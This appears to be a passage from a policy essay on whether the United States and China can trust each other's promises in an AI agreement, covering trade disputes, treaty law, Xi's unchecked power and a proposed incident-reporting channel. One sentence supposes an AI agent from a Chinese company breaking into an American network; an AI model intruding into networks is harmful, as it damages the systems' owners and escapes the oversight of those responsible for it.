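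China has kept some of its promises. It lost a World Trade Organization case over its limits on rare-earth exports in 2014 and dropped them the following year. In late November 2026 a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets, which helped to meet a pledge from the May summit. Beijing seems to keep promises more often when outsiders can see whether it has. The Boeing order was public, whereas it is hard to prove who ordered a theft of trade secrets. This is a reason to insist on inspections as part of an agreement rather than to rule one out.

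Chinese officials have equally good reasons to doubt American promises, though more because American policy changes than because of secret cheating. The United States left the Iran agreement in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its main limits. China's commerce ministry said the November rule on renting chips violated understandings between the two presidents. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said American agencies have "different practices". A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask whether the treasury secretary, who offers cooperation, can speak for the Commerce Department, which writes the chip rules.

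American law makes a lasting promise difficult. A formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, which few presidents could obtain for a deal with China. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president can end it as easily. Presidents have also left treaties without asking Congress, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to stop Jimmy Carter from ending a defence treaty with Taiwan. Congress could make withdrawal harder. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a new law. A similar rule for an AI agreement would give Beijing some protection, though nobody has tested the NATO rule in court.

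Xi faces no comparable limits, so he can make or abandon an agreement quickly. He is likely to remain in power beyond 2027, which makes Chinese policy steadier for now. But no Chinese court or legislature could hold him to a promise, and few officials would dare to object if he ordered a secret project.

Neither government should therefore rely on the other's good intentions. They could begin with the incident channel, where they would lose little from a broken promise and learn a lot. If an AI agent from a Chinese company broke into an American network and Beijing reported it before Washington found out, American officials would have some evidence that China discloses embarrassing facts. China could judge the United States in the same way. Past crises are not reassuring. In February 2023, China refused a call from the American defence secretary hours after the United States shot down a Chinese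 balloon, and a government that refuses such a call is unlikely to open its data centres to inspection.
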